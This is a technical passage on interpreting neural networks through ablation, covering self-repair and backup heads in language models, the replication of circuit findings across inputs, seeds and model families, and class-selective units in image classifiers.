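A head can pass all these tests and still contribute to predictions on prose. Suppose it raises the logit of the correct token by 0.5 on both code and prose, but when it is removed, other heads make up almost all of the missing 0.5 on prose and none of it on code. Removing the head would seem to affect only code, although it contributed equally to both. This compensation by other heads is called *self-repair*.

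Measuring self-repair means comparing a component's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit of the correct token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the component is ablated and later components can change their outputs in response. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3.

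In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce that answer's logit, reduced it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

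The paper also rules out dropout, a popular explanation for why networks have spare components. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which favors networks with spares, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, the rest of the network overcompensated and the prediction improved. Researchers therefore cannot use a standard percentage to correct an ablation effect.

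### Backup or reduced opposition

Part of self-repair is a side effect of layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the transformer computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger, including other evidence for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

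They also found neurons that counteract earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' values in steps, from normal to the value for the opposite statement, and measured how 81 later units responded. Of these units, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Backup units would be expected to stay inactive until the signal fell far enough and then switch on.

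The proportional response is well supported, since lines fitted to three steps predicted the results at two intermediate steps fairly well. It is less clear how general the response is. All the evidence from these four models comes from a single task, and the 81 units were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. In a further test on GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that could respond followed the same pattern. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked, but those checks reversed a signal rather than removing a head, so this doesn't contradict the earlier 30%.

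The two explanations have different consequences for a claim about categories. If a head adds 0.5 on prose and other components respond by subtracting 0.3, the intact model gains only 0.2 from the head, and the ablation effect is a fair measure of that net contribution. With a true backup, the intact model gains the full 0.5 from the head, and the backup compensates only after the ablation.

Self-repair matters less to someone who just wants to delete the head, because if other heads take over, the deletion doesn't hurt the model's performance on prose. It matters more to someone who wants to explain what the head does, or who plans to change several components at once and might remove the backups too.

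### Removing several heads together

The most direct way to look for backups is to remove them along with the head. The best-studied case is GPT-2 choosing between two names to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. That contribution rose gradually as they removed more name movers, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' account better than a sudden switch would.

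Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any method that scores components one at a time in the intact network. This is a second problem for claims that a component serves only one class of input, because the supposed code head may itself be a backup for prose, with no effect on prose until some other head fails.

Their method finds backups by measuring each head's ablation effect in the intact network and again after removing a chosen set of heads, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single ablation. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, lowered the score to 0.40. The growth therefore depended on which heads were missing, not just on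 how badly the network was damaged.

To apply this to the code head, a researcher would remove it and look for heads whose effect on prose grows. They would then remove those heads and test whether also removing the code head further reduces performance on prose. Trying every combination is impractical, because even in GPT-2 there are about 477,000 ways to choose three other heads to remove with a given head.

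Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured how strongly groups of heads depend on one another in the same task. His measure is the *interaction between components*, which compares the joint effect of removing two groups with the sum of their separate effects:

I = Δ(both groups) − Δ(first group) − Δ(second group).

Here Δ is the fall in the model's preference for the right name, in logits. This interaction compares two sets of components on the same input, unlike the interaction between categories. On one sentence template, Δ was 0.463 after removing the name movers, 0.350 after removing the backups, and 1.869 after removing both. If the effects were additive, removing both would have given 0.813, so the interaction was about 1.06.

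A larger interaction involved two *negative name movers*, heads that suppress names that earlier heads have copied. The table shows mean-ablation results averaged over eight sentence types.

| Heads removed | Change in preference for the right name (logits) |
|---|---|
| Name movers | −0.304 |
| Negative name movers | +2.270 |
| Both, if the effects simply added up | +1.966 |
| Both, as measured | +0.136 |

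The interaction was 1.830 logits (95% interval 1.569 to 2.076), and 1.681 when Erramilli zeroed the heads instead. Once the name movers are removed, the negative heads have much less to suppress, so removing the negative heads as well barely helps. Someone who tested the negative heads only after removing the name movers might conclude that this task hardly involves them.

Erramilli also tried to predict the effects of removing other combinations of these heads. Adding the interaction between name movers and negative name movers to the prediction reduced the average error from 0.386 to 0.259 logits, while adding the interaction between name movers and backups reduced it only to 0.377. A large loss from a joint ablation can therefore reveal a backup, but the loss may also be small because the removed components oppose each other.

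### Direct contributions and restoration

Another remedy is to measure the head's direct effect on prose. Compensation by later components doesn't change this measurement, because it uses only the head's own output and keeps the normalization at its value in the intact network. A large direct effect combined with a small ablation effect is a sign of self-repair.

A small direct effect is harder to interpret, because a head early in the network may affect the logits almost entirely by passing information to later heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, removing early layers had a large total effect even though their direct effects were close to zero. Direct effect is therefore most useful as a measure for heads near the output.

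A third remedy is to disrupt the whole computation, for example by running the network on a sentence with different names, and then restore only the head's original output. If this brings back some of the model's preference for the original answer, the head carries relevant information. A backup can't mask this effect by supplying the original answer, because its input has been disrupted too.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) both removes and restores attention heads, because other components can preserve a behavior after the heads are removed, even when restoring the heads would change it. The paper also warns that successful restoration doesn't prove the heads are sufficient on their own, since the rest of the network is still running.

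Restoration is easier to apply to a choice between two names than to prose in general, because ordinary prose has no obvious disrupted counterpart. A practical compromise is to replace every head's output with a resampled one, restore one head's original output, and compare the gain on prose with the gain from restoring matched controls. If removing the head passes the equivalence test, restoring it adds nothing on prose, and removing it still has no effect once likely backups are gone, self-repair is unlikely to explain the lack of effect.

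### What an exclusive effect would prove

Even a perfect result would not establish what a component does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 11% were each needed for only one or two of the games.

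Removing some transistors therefore affected only Donkey Kong among these three games. But the 6502 is a general-purpose chip with no part designed for Donkey Kong. Its transistors carry out small operations, such as a step in adding two numbers. A game fails if it depends on an operation that the missing transistor supports, and different games depend on different operations. Jonas and Kording called the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor grossly misleading and doubted that the pattern would extend to other games.

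A common criticism of the experiment is that games were the wrong categories. Comparing programs that add with programs that only move data might have revealed the transistors involved in addition. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to many ablation studies, because "code" and "French" are also categories that people find natural, and a network may divide its computation differently.

Others object that chips and brains are too different for the comparison to mean much, and Jonas and Kording also urged caution about generalizing from one to the other. The objection partly applies to neural networks too, because engineers designed the 6502 before anyone had written these games for it, whereas training shapes a language model on the kind of text it will later process. A network could therefore develop a component for French, while the chip could not have developed one for Donkey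 Kong. But the ablation result alone can't show whether a component is specific to French or performs a general operation that, among the categories tested, only French needs.

The chip experiment also used a crude measure, since a game either started or didn't. Network researchers can measure small losses, examine what a head attends to, and predict the head's effect on new inputs. For example, they can use legal citations to distinguish a bracket head from a code head.

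Editing may not require the explanation. Someone who plays only Space Invaders and Pitfall could remove a transistor that Donkey Kong needs but those two games don't, and notice no difference, although a fourth game might need it.

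## Repeating the test on other inputs and other models

Even a statistically sound result comes from one set of inputs, one search for components and one trained network. Repeating the test while changing one of these at a time shows how far the claim extends, and each change could show a different part of it to be false.

| What changes | What a failure would count against |
|---|---|
| The inputs, with the same template | The effect is more than a quirk of the first sample |
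| The template | The effect survives a change of wording |
| The stratum inside the category, such as Java instead of Python | The component serves the whole category |
| The stratum outside the category, such as chemical formulas | The component serves only the category |
| The extraction run, meaning a fresh search for components | These components, rather than many possible substitutes, do the work |
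| The training seed, which sets the random starting weights | This design and training data reliably produce such a component |
| The model family | Language models in general develop such a component |

If a test in either of the last two rows fails, the original finding still holds for the original network. Someone who wants to edit one model therefore needs only the first five rows, while a claim that "language models have code heads" needs all seven. Few studies complete all seven. *Position* (2026) points out that most research on *circuits* (sets of connected components that together perform a task) examines a single model, often at a single point in its training.

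### How often subgroup claims in medicine hold up

A survey of 64 randomized trials found 117 subgroup claims in their abstracts. Of these claims, 46 had a significant interaction test, and the trial researchers had planned 13 of those 46 analyses in advance. Researchers tried to corroborate five of the 46 claims in later trials or meta-analyses, and found no significant difference between the subgroups for any of the five.

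Five attempts are too few to estimate the replication rate precisely. If half of all such findings could be replicated, five failures in a row would happen about 3% of the time, so the true rate is probably below half. But some attempts may have been too small to detect an interaction. Nobody had tried to corroborate the other 41 findings, which is also worrying.

A result with a very small p-value still needs to be repeated. *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids* cites a trial of surgery on the neck arteries in which the benefit varied with the patient's month of birth (p < 0.001). According to *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights*, subgroup differences in heart failure trials with no overall effect usually fail to replicate, even when the researchers planned the comparison and balanced the treatment groups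 within each subgroup.

People who study neural networks rarely lack the data to repeat a test, whereas medical researchers often can't repeat a subgroup analysis for that reason. *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews* looked at 928 reviews, of which 189 planned to compare age groups. In 162 of those, the comparison never took place, commonly because the trials provided too little information.

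### New inputs and new templates

The easiest change is to use new inputs from the same template, which held-out data already provides. This is important because a component's effect can vary greatly from one input to the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found so much variation that they recommend treating the effect as a random variable rather than a fixed property of the component. They also found that small changes to the inputs or settings produced very different circuits.

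Some results carry over from artificial prompts to ordinary text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used synthetic sequences to find four heads that help the model OLMoE continue a repeated sequence. On web text, at places where an earlier sequence recurred, removing these heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

New templates are a harder test. In the task where a model chooses between two names, the repeated name, such as John, can come second in the opening pair ("Mary and John") or first ("John and Mary"). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2. The circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each order of the names, and other differences in wording had no clear effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports little overlap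 between circuits from different templates in two models and three tasks. It concludes that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited.

That conclusion relies on overlap, which measures whether two searches selected the same connections. Low overlap could mean the model processes the templates differently. It could also mean the model has many interchangeable routes and the two searches happened to keep different ones. A researcher has to test the circuit from one template on the other to distinguish these explanations.

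### Moving a head's output to another prompt

New prompts can also test the stronger claim that a head carries a particular instruction, such as "add these times". If it does, copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model more likely to answer with the sum.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, first searched three models with 7 to 8 billion weights for attention heads whose removal mainly hurt performance on one of five kinds of prompt: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on clock times and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of prompt. The most important of the five was in the first layer. After removing it, Quirke restored its original output at the prompt positions,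 which repaired 82% of the damage.

The head seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add, although many researchers would accept the evidence above as showing that it handles time arithmetic. When Quirke copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats. The equivalent rise was 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts required the same operation.

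Eight heads or sets of heads passed the earlier checks, including restoration within the prompt, but none passed this one. In some cases nothing changed, and in others the controls changed just as much. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type.

The method can detect some transferable information. An internal vector already known to represent a comparison task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified. It had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, which is closer to the failed tests. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the heads carry no instruction. His results also don't contradict the category-specific effect on clock times, since a head can matter more for time arithmetic without selecting the operation.

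### Phantom specialization

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of strata, tests whether a model uses different connections to copy rare and common words. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to supply the target next. All the words in a prompt came from the same one of four frequency bands.

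Each band had 703 lowercase words, with word lengths matched across bands, so length and capital letters could not explain a difference between bands. A control condition drew from all four bands in proportion to how often each word appeared in the training data. The models were five versions of Pythia, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The four larger ones answered at least 92.9% correctly in every band, which also rules out large differences in difficulty.

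An algorithm called ACDC found each circuit by testing the model's connections one at a time. It replaced each connection's value with the value from a prompt without the repetition, and discarded the connection if the model's output hardly changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this three times for each model and condition, with new words and prompts, which gave 5 models × 5 conditions × 3 runs = 75 circuits.

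In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined connections, and two runs on the same band shared only 38%. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap was statistically detectable in all five models, but it was never more than about 3 percentage points. The circuits looked specialized because the overlap between bands was low and the circuits for rarer words were larger. A researcher who found only one circuit per band could not have known that repeating the search on the same band would produce nearly as much disagreement.

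Only 1% to 2% of the "band-specific" connections, those that appeared in a single condition, turned up in all three runs, compared with 57% to 82% of the connections common to all five conditions.

### Transfer efficiency

To test whether the band-specific connections do anything special, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the common core, the connections found in every condition. They added one band's specific connections and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions. *Transfer efficiency* is the ratio of these gains:

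transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the connections' own condition.

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the connections help equally in every condition, and a value near 0 means they help only in the condition where the search found them. In the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, the connections raised accuracy by an average of 51.3 percentage points on their own condition and 48.5 on the others, giving a transfer efficiency of 48.5/51.3, or about 0.945. Across the five models, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

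It isn't entirely clear which connections the test added. In every model, adding them produced a gain on their own condition equal to the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. But the paper also reports that connections unique to one condition contribute almost nothing once the circuit includes those found in at least three conditions. The test may therefore have added all of the full circuit's connections outside the core. If so, it shows that a circuit found on one band works almost as well on the others. That is still evidence against specialization, but we learn less about the connections unique to a band.

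Other tests in the study support the same conclusion. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. When the researchers replaced the internal vector at the last position in those models with one from a prompt in another band, the models gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band worked no better. With a second search method, the researchers found largely different connections and no consistent advantage for a band's own circuit.

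### The small advantage that remained

The gain was still 1.6 to 2.9 points larger on a circuit's own band, a statistically significant difference in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the resample ablation they used to disable the connections outside the circuit, because it was no longer significant with zero or mean ablation. The table shows two of the models, with gains in percentage points.

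| Model | Ablation | Gain on own band | Gain on others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Resample | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.2 |
| Pythia-160M | Zero | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | Mean | 40.1 | 38.6 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-1B | Resample | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-1B | Zero | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1B | Mean | 42.7 | 35.8 | 6.9 |

The zero-ablation result for the smaller model supports the proposed explanation. In the larger model, zero ablation almost stopped the circuits from working, so there was no gain to compare. Under mean ablation, the larger model's difference grew from 2.8 to 6.9 points but became too noisy to be significant. The two models next to it in size show the same pattern, so a small advantage may be real.

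The test had 80% power only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. These thresholds are approximate because the 15 comparisons per model came from only three runs. The data do, however, rule out a largely separate circuit for each band.

### A case with two real mechanisms

A method that never finds specialization would also have produced these results. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table after the other.

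Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse. This double dissociation showed, before any search for circuits, that the two rules relied on different components. The usual procedure then detected the difference in all six. Transfer efficiency between the rules averaged −0.06, and the circuits overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for two runs on the same rule.

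This shows that the method can detect a clear separation, but a split between attention heads and MLP blocks is an easy case. Two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be harder to tell apart.

The researchers also repeated the main comparison on grammar. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Across three matched frequency bands, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. A circuit's advantage on its own band was 0.2 to 1.9 points, and only the largest was significant after correction for testing five models. Unlike in the main comparison, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

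### How the choice of analysis changes the circuit

Two researchers can also find different circuits for the same model and task because they make different reasonable choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often this happens on a task where GPT-2 chooses between two names. He combined published options for the search method, the ablation, the measure of success, the circuit's size and other settings into 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. He summarized each circuit in a short statement of which layers it mostly occupied and how many components it involved.

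Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common statement placed the behavior in early layers, and the second most common in late layers. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but holding it fixed only reduced disagreement to 59%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed. For random circuits the figure was 38%, so the search results are not purely random.

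Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable in the way Bayat Makou and colleagues describe. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but their overall accuracies would produce nearly that much agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. In the phantom specialization study, kappa was also near zero for two circuits from the same band, so a low value can occur without different mechanisms. Also, a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of GPT-2's 32,491 connections. The smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, roughly what guessing between two names would give, so they can't show that there are several ways of performing the task well. The instability is still a serious problem for anyone who reports one circuit from one analysis. A claim about a component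 should come with results from several defensible settings, chosen in advance.

### New training seeds

Training the same design on the same data from different random starting weights produces networks that perform about equally well. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether these networks also develop the same attention heads. They trained 26 designs, with 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each design the size of GPT-2. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another copy that attended most similarly on the same prompts.

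In one eight-layer design, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the end. Longer prompts lowered the similarity, while a training setting that limits weight growth raised it. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than the other heads in their layer.

These scores compare attention, not ablation effects. They are also higher for heads with common patterns, because a head that resembles its neighbors is easy to match in another copy. Middle-layer heads were the least like their neighbors, which probably explains part of their low scores.

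A replication can succeed even if it finds the head in a different place. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components of two networks can correspond: their function, when they develop in training, their position, their relations to other components, and the region of weight space they occupy. He followed heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes. The heads appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their layers varied more. A claim that a network has a head for code is about function, so the researcher should search each new network again and test whatever head the search finds.

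### Four tasks in three model families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models that each use about 1 billion weights per token. Xu grouped each model's heads by what they attend to, mean-ablated one group at a time, and measured the change in accuracy on four tasks. The table shows the group with the largest loss, in percentage points.

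| Task | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two names | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads attending to the repeated name, −32 | Heads attending to the right name, −18 |
| Give a year later than the first | Heads attending to the first year, −69 | None | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Continue a sequence, such as days | "Successor" heads, −38 | "Successor" heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
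| Recall which city a person lives in | Filtered city heads, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

On the first task, removing the previous-token heads destroyed Pythia's performance but raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. A researcher who tested only Pythia and assumed the other two models behaved the same way would have been badly wrong.

Xu stresses that no two of the 12 results share both the same type of head and the same size of effect, but this exaggerates the variety because effect sizes rarely match exactly. For example, OLMo and OLMoE both rely mainly on previous-token heads for the cities, with similar losses. Xu studied only one model from each family, so the differences could come from the family, the training data or the random seed. Separating these would require several training runs of each model.

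Attention patterns were often a poor guide to what the heads did. In Pythia, removing the five heads that best fit the pattern for recalling a person's city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of these heads attended mainly to the first token and less to the cities. The filtered set in the table excludes such heads. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where it removed heads the model needed.

In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the right name also raised accuracy on the first task, by 7 points, and Xu concludes that these heads accompany the computation without contributing to it. But removing the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 33 points, and removing both groups lowered it by 53. The heads that attend to the right name therefore do contribute when the other group is missing, as a backup would.

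Xu compared several of the groups with ten sets of random heads from the same layers. In the first layer, this control did not clearly distinguish the chosen heads from random ones. All five of OLMo's successor heads are in that layer, and removing them lowered the score by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by an average of 58, with a standard deviation of 18. The difference is only about 1.3 standard deviations, which is weak evidence that the successor heads have anything to do with sequences. For heads in the first layer, the effect of removing them on other tasks is a more useful comparison than the effect of removing other heads in the layer.

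### A table of components and strata

A researcher can check several levels of replication at once by searching for components separately on each stratum, then testing each resulting set on every stratum. The table gives invented losses, in nats, on held-out inputs for four sets of five heads.

| Heads found on | Python | Java | SQL | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
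| Java | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SQL | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Prose | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Matched controls | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The diagonal, from the top left to the prose heads' loss on prose, shows how much each set of heads matters on the stratum where the search found it. Within a row, a larger loss on Python than on SQL doesn't show that the heads are specific to Python, because Python is easier to disrupt in this model. Disrupting the Python heads raises loss by 0.30 nats on Python and only 0.12 on SQL, but disrupting the SQL heads also raises loss more on Python than on SQL.

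The right comparison is down a column, which keeps the test inputs the same. On Python, ablating the Python heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats, while ablating the other two sets of code heads raises it by an average of 0.285, a difference of 0.015. For Java and SQL, the corresponding difference is 0.005, so there is little sign of separate heads for each programming language. On prose, ablating the prose heads raises the loss by 0.25, and ablating the code heads raises it by at most 0.02. Ablating the prose heads does little more damage to code than ablating the controls. These results support a claim about code as a whole.

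If each set of heads mattered only on its own stratum, the researcher should replace the claim about code with narrower claims about Python, Java and SQL. If ablating the Python heads caused large losses in every column, including prose, those heads would be generally useful.

The phantom specialization study shows that comparing results within a row can be misleading. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the rarest band averaged 80% accuracy on their own band and 91% on the other conditions. Circuits from the most common band averaged 92% on their own and 78% on the others. Within the rows, the rare-word circuits seem to perform worse on their own band, and the common-word circuits seem to specialize in theirs. But rare words were harder for every circuit, and the rare-word circuits were larger, which helped them on the other conditions. Each set in the table should therefore have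 the same number of components.

The researcher also needs several extraction runs per stratum to judge whether a diagonal advantage exceeds the variation between searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs, or five for models with a billion or more weights, and keeping only the components that most runs select. To get a p-value, the researcher can shuffle the row labels within each run and recalculate the average advantage. With three strata and three runs, there are 6³ = 216 labelings, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005. To claim that the strata share their components, the researcher must show that the interval for the advantage lies inside the equivalence margin.

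For a new training seed or model family, the researcher should rebuild the whole table, starting with the search for heads, because the fifth head in layer 8 of one network has no fixed counterpart in another. The claim about code replicates if the heads found using any one programming language again matter for all the programming languages and hardly at all for prose, whichever layers the heads are in.

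## Claims about class-specific units in image classifiers

Researchers first debated class-specific components at length in image classifiers, mostly between 2018 and 2020. These networks are now old and small, but they suit the question well because every image has a label, so researchers can score each class separately.

Most of these image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a grid of outputs, called a feature map, that records where the filter's pattern appears in the picture. In this literature, a *unit* is one whole feature map or, in networks without filters, one neuron.

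### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a unit prefers one class with the formula

selectivity = (m − r)/(m + r).

Here m is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and r is its average activity on all the other classes. Activity is never negative in these networks, so the index ranges from 0 (equal activity on every class) to 1 (activity on only one class).

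Suppose a network sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place, and a unit averages 3.0 on bedrooms and 0.5 on everything else. Its index is 2.5/3.5 = 0.71. If the unit also averages 3.0 on ten other kinds of place that contain beds, its average over the 364 kinds other than bedrooms rises only to 0.57, and the index falls only to 0.68. This index, like the simpler one in the example of dogs and cats, barely distinguishes a unit for one class from a unit for several.

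Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity index with how much the network's overall loss increased. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. In a network trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, selective units mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even harm performance, and that studying them may be a misleading way to understand a network.

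These results count against the idea that selective units are a network's most important parts. They don't test whether the units serve their preferred classes, because removing a unit that serves only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would barely change the overall loss.

Morcos and colleagues probably didn't exaggerate the damage by setting units to zero. This hurt the CIFAR-10 networks less than setting the units to their averages did, whereas in GPT-2 zeroing does more damage. Zeroing probably did less damage in the image networks because their units often output exactly zero anyway.

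### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but scored each class separately. In one network, an AlexNet trained on images of 365 kinds of place, a unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

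Each class has 200 test pictures, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the 365 class accuracies. Youth hostels add 23/365 = 0.06 points to the overall loss, and bedrooms add 15/365 = 0.04. Together they make up about half of the 0.2 points, which leaves an average loss of about 0.1 points for each of the other 363 classes. Misclassifying every picture of one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points.

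The losses also need to be checked against chance. This layer's 256 units form 93,440 pairs of unit and class, and an impressive example could simply be the most extreme of them. A loss of 23 points is a net loss of 46 pictures. Suppose 56 youth hostel pictures went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would have a probability of about seven in a billion. Multiplying by 93,440 gives 0.0006, so the result is still clearly significant after a Bonferroni correction.

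The loss on bedrooms is a net 30 pictures. If 10 pictures again improved, the p-value would be about 0.00002, which would not be significant after the same correction. The correction is hardly necessary here, because anyone who knew that the unit responds to beds would have predicted a loss on bedrooms. However, Zhou and colleagues used the same pictures to identify what excites each unit and to measure accuracy, so a second set of pictures would have made a cleaner test.

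They also reported that more than half of the units in this layer cost at least one class over 10 points. This is less striking than it sounds, because the largest of 365 changes will be fairly large by chance. If removing a unit randomly turned 5% of each class's pictures from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the largest drop would average nearly 7 points. Two of their findings make chance an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern:

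- Chance would produce gains as large as the losses, but the largest gains were slight.
- Removing random mixtures of the layer's units produced smaller maximum drops than removing single units. This is a good control, because it involves the same search over 365 classes.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues removed the units that mattered most for a class, one after another. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. The first two figures are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers appear to have chosen the units and measured the drop in accuracy on the same images.

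A unit's selectivity helped predict which class its removal would damage most, although it didn't predict overall damage in the way people had expected. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights. They used three to learn how a unit's selectivity for each class relates to the class most damaged by its removal, then made predictions for the other two. They named the right class for 38% of units, while random guessing among 365 classes would succeed about 0.3% of the time. The relationship held across training seeds, but the predictions were still wrong for most units.

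The bed unit therefore has a well-supported category-specific effect. The evidence doesn't show that this effect is exclusive, because accuracy on at least two classes depends on the unit and nobody tested whether the losses on the remaining classes were negligible. "Beds" also describes the unit's function better than either class name does. Comparing youth hostel pictures with and without beds would test that description directly.

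### Comparing units across layers

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, proposed another reason why selective units had seemed unimportant. In the small networks they studied, neurons in later layers tended to be more selective, but removing neurons from earlier layers did more damage. Mixing the layers can then reverse the relationship between selectivity and importance, as in these invented numbers:

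| Neuron | Selectivity | Loss in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer, less selective | 0.1 | 10 |
| Early layer, more selective | 0.3 | 14 |
| Late layer, less selective | 0.6 | 1 |
| Late layer, more selective | 0.8 | 3 |

The more selective neuron in each layer matters more, but the selective neurons seem to matter less when all four are compared together. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Amjad and colleagues found it in real networks by removing neurons in order of selectivity, first across the whole network and then one layer at a time. They averaged the results over 35 to 50 training runs for each setting.

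The paradox can't fully explain the earlier findings, because Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer separately and found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. The networks also differed. Morcos and colleagues generally used batch normalization, a training technique that rescales each unit's activity, and Amjad and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in networks trained with it.

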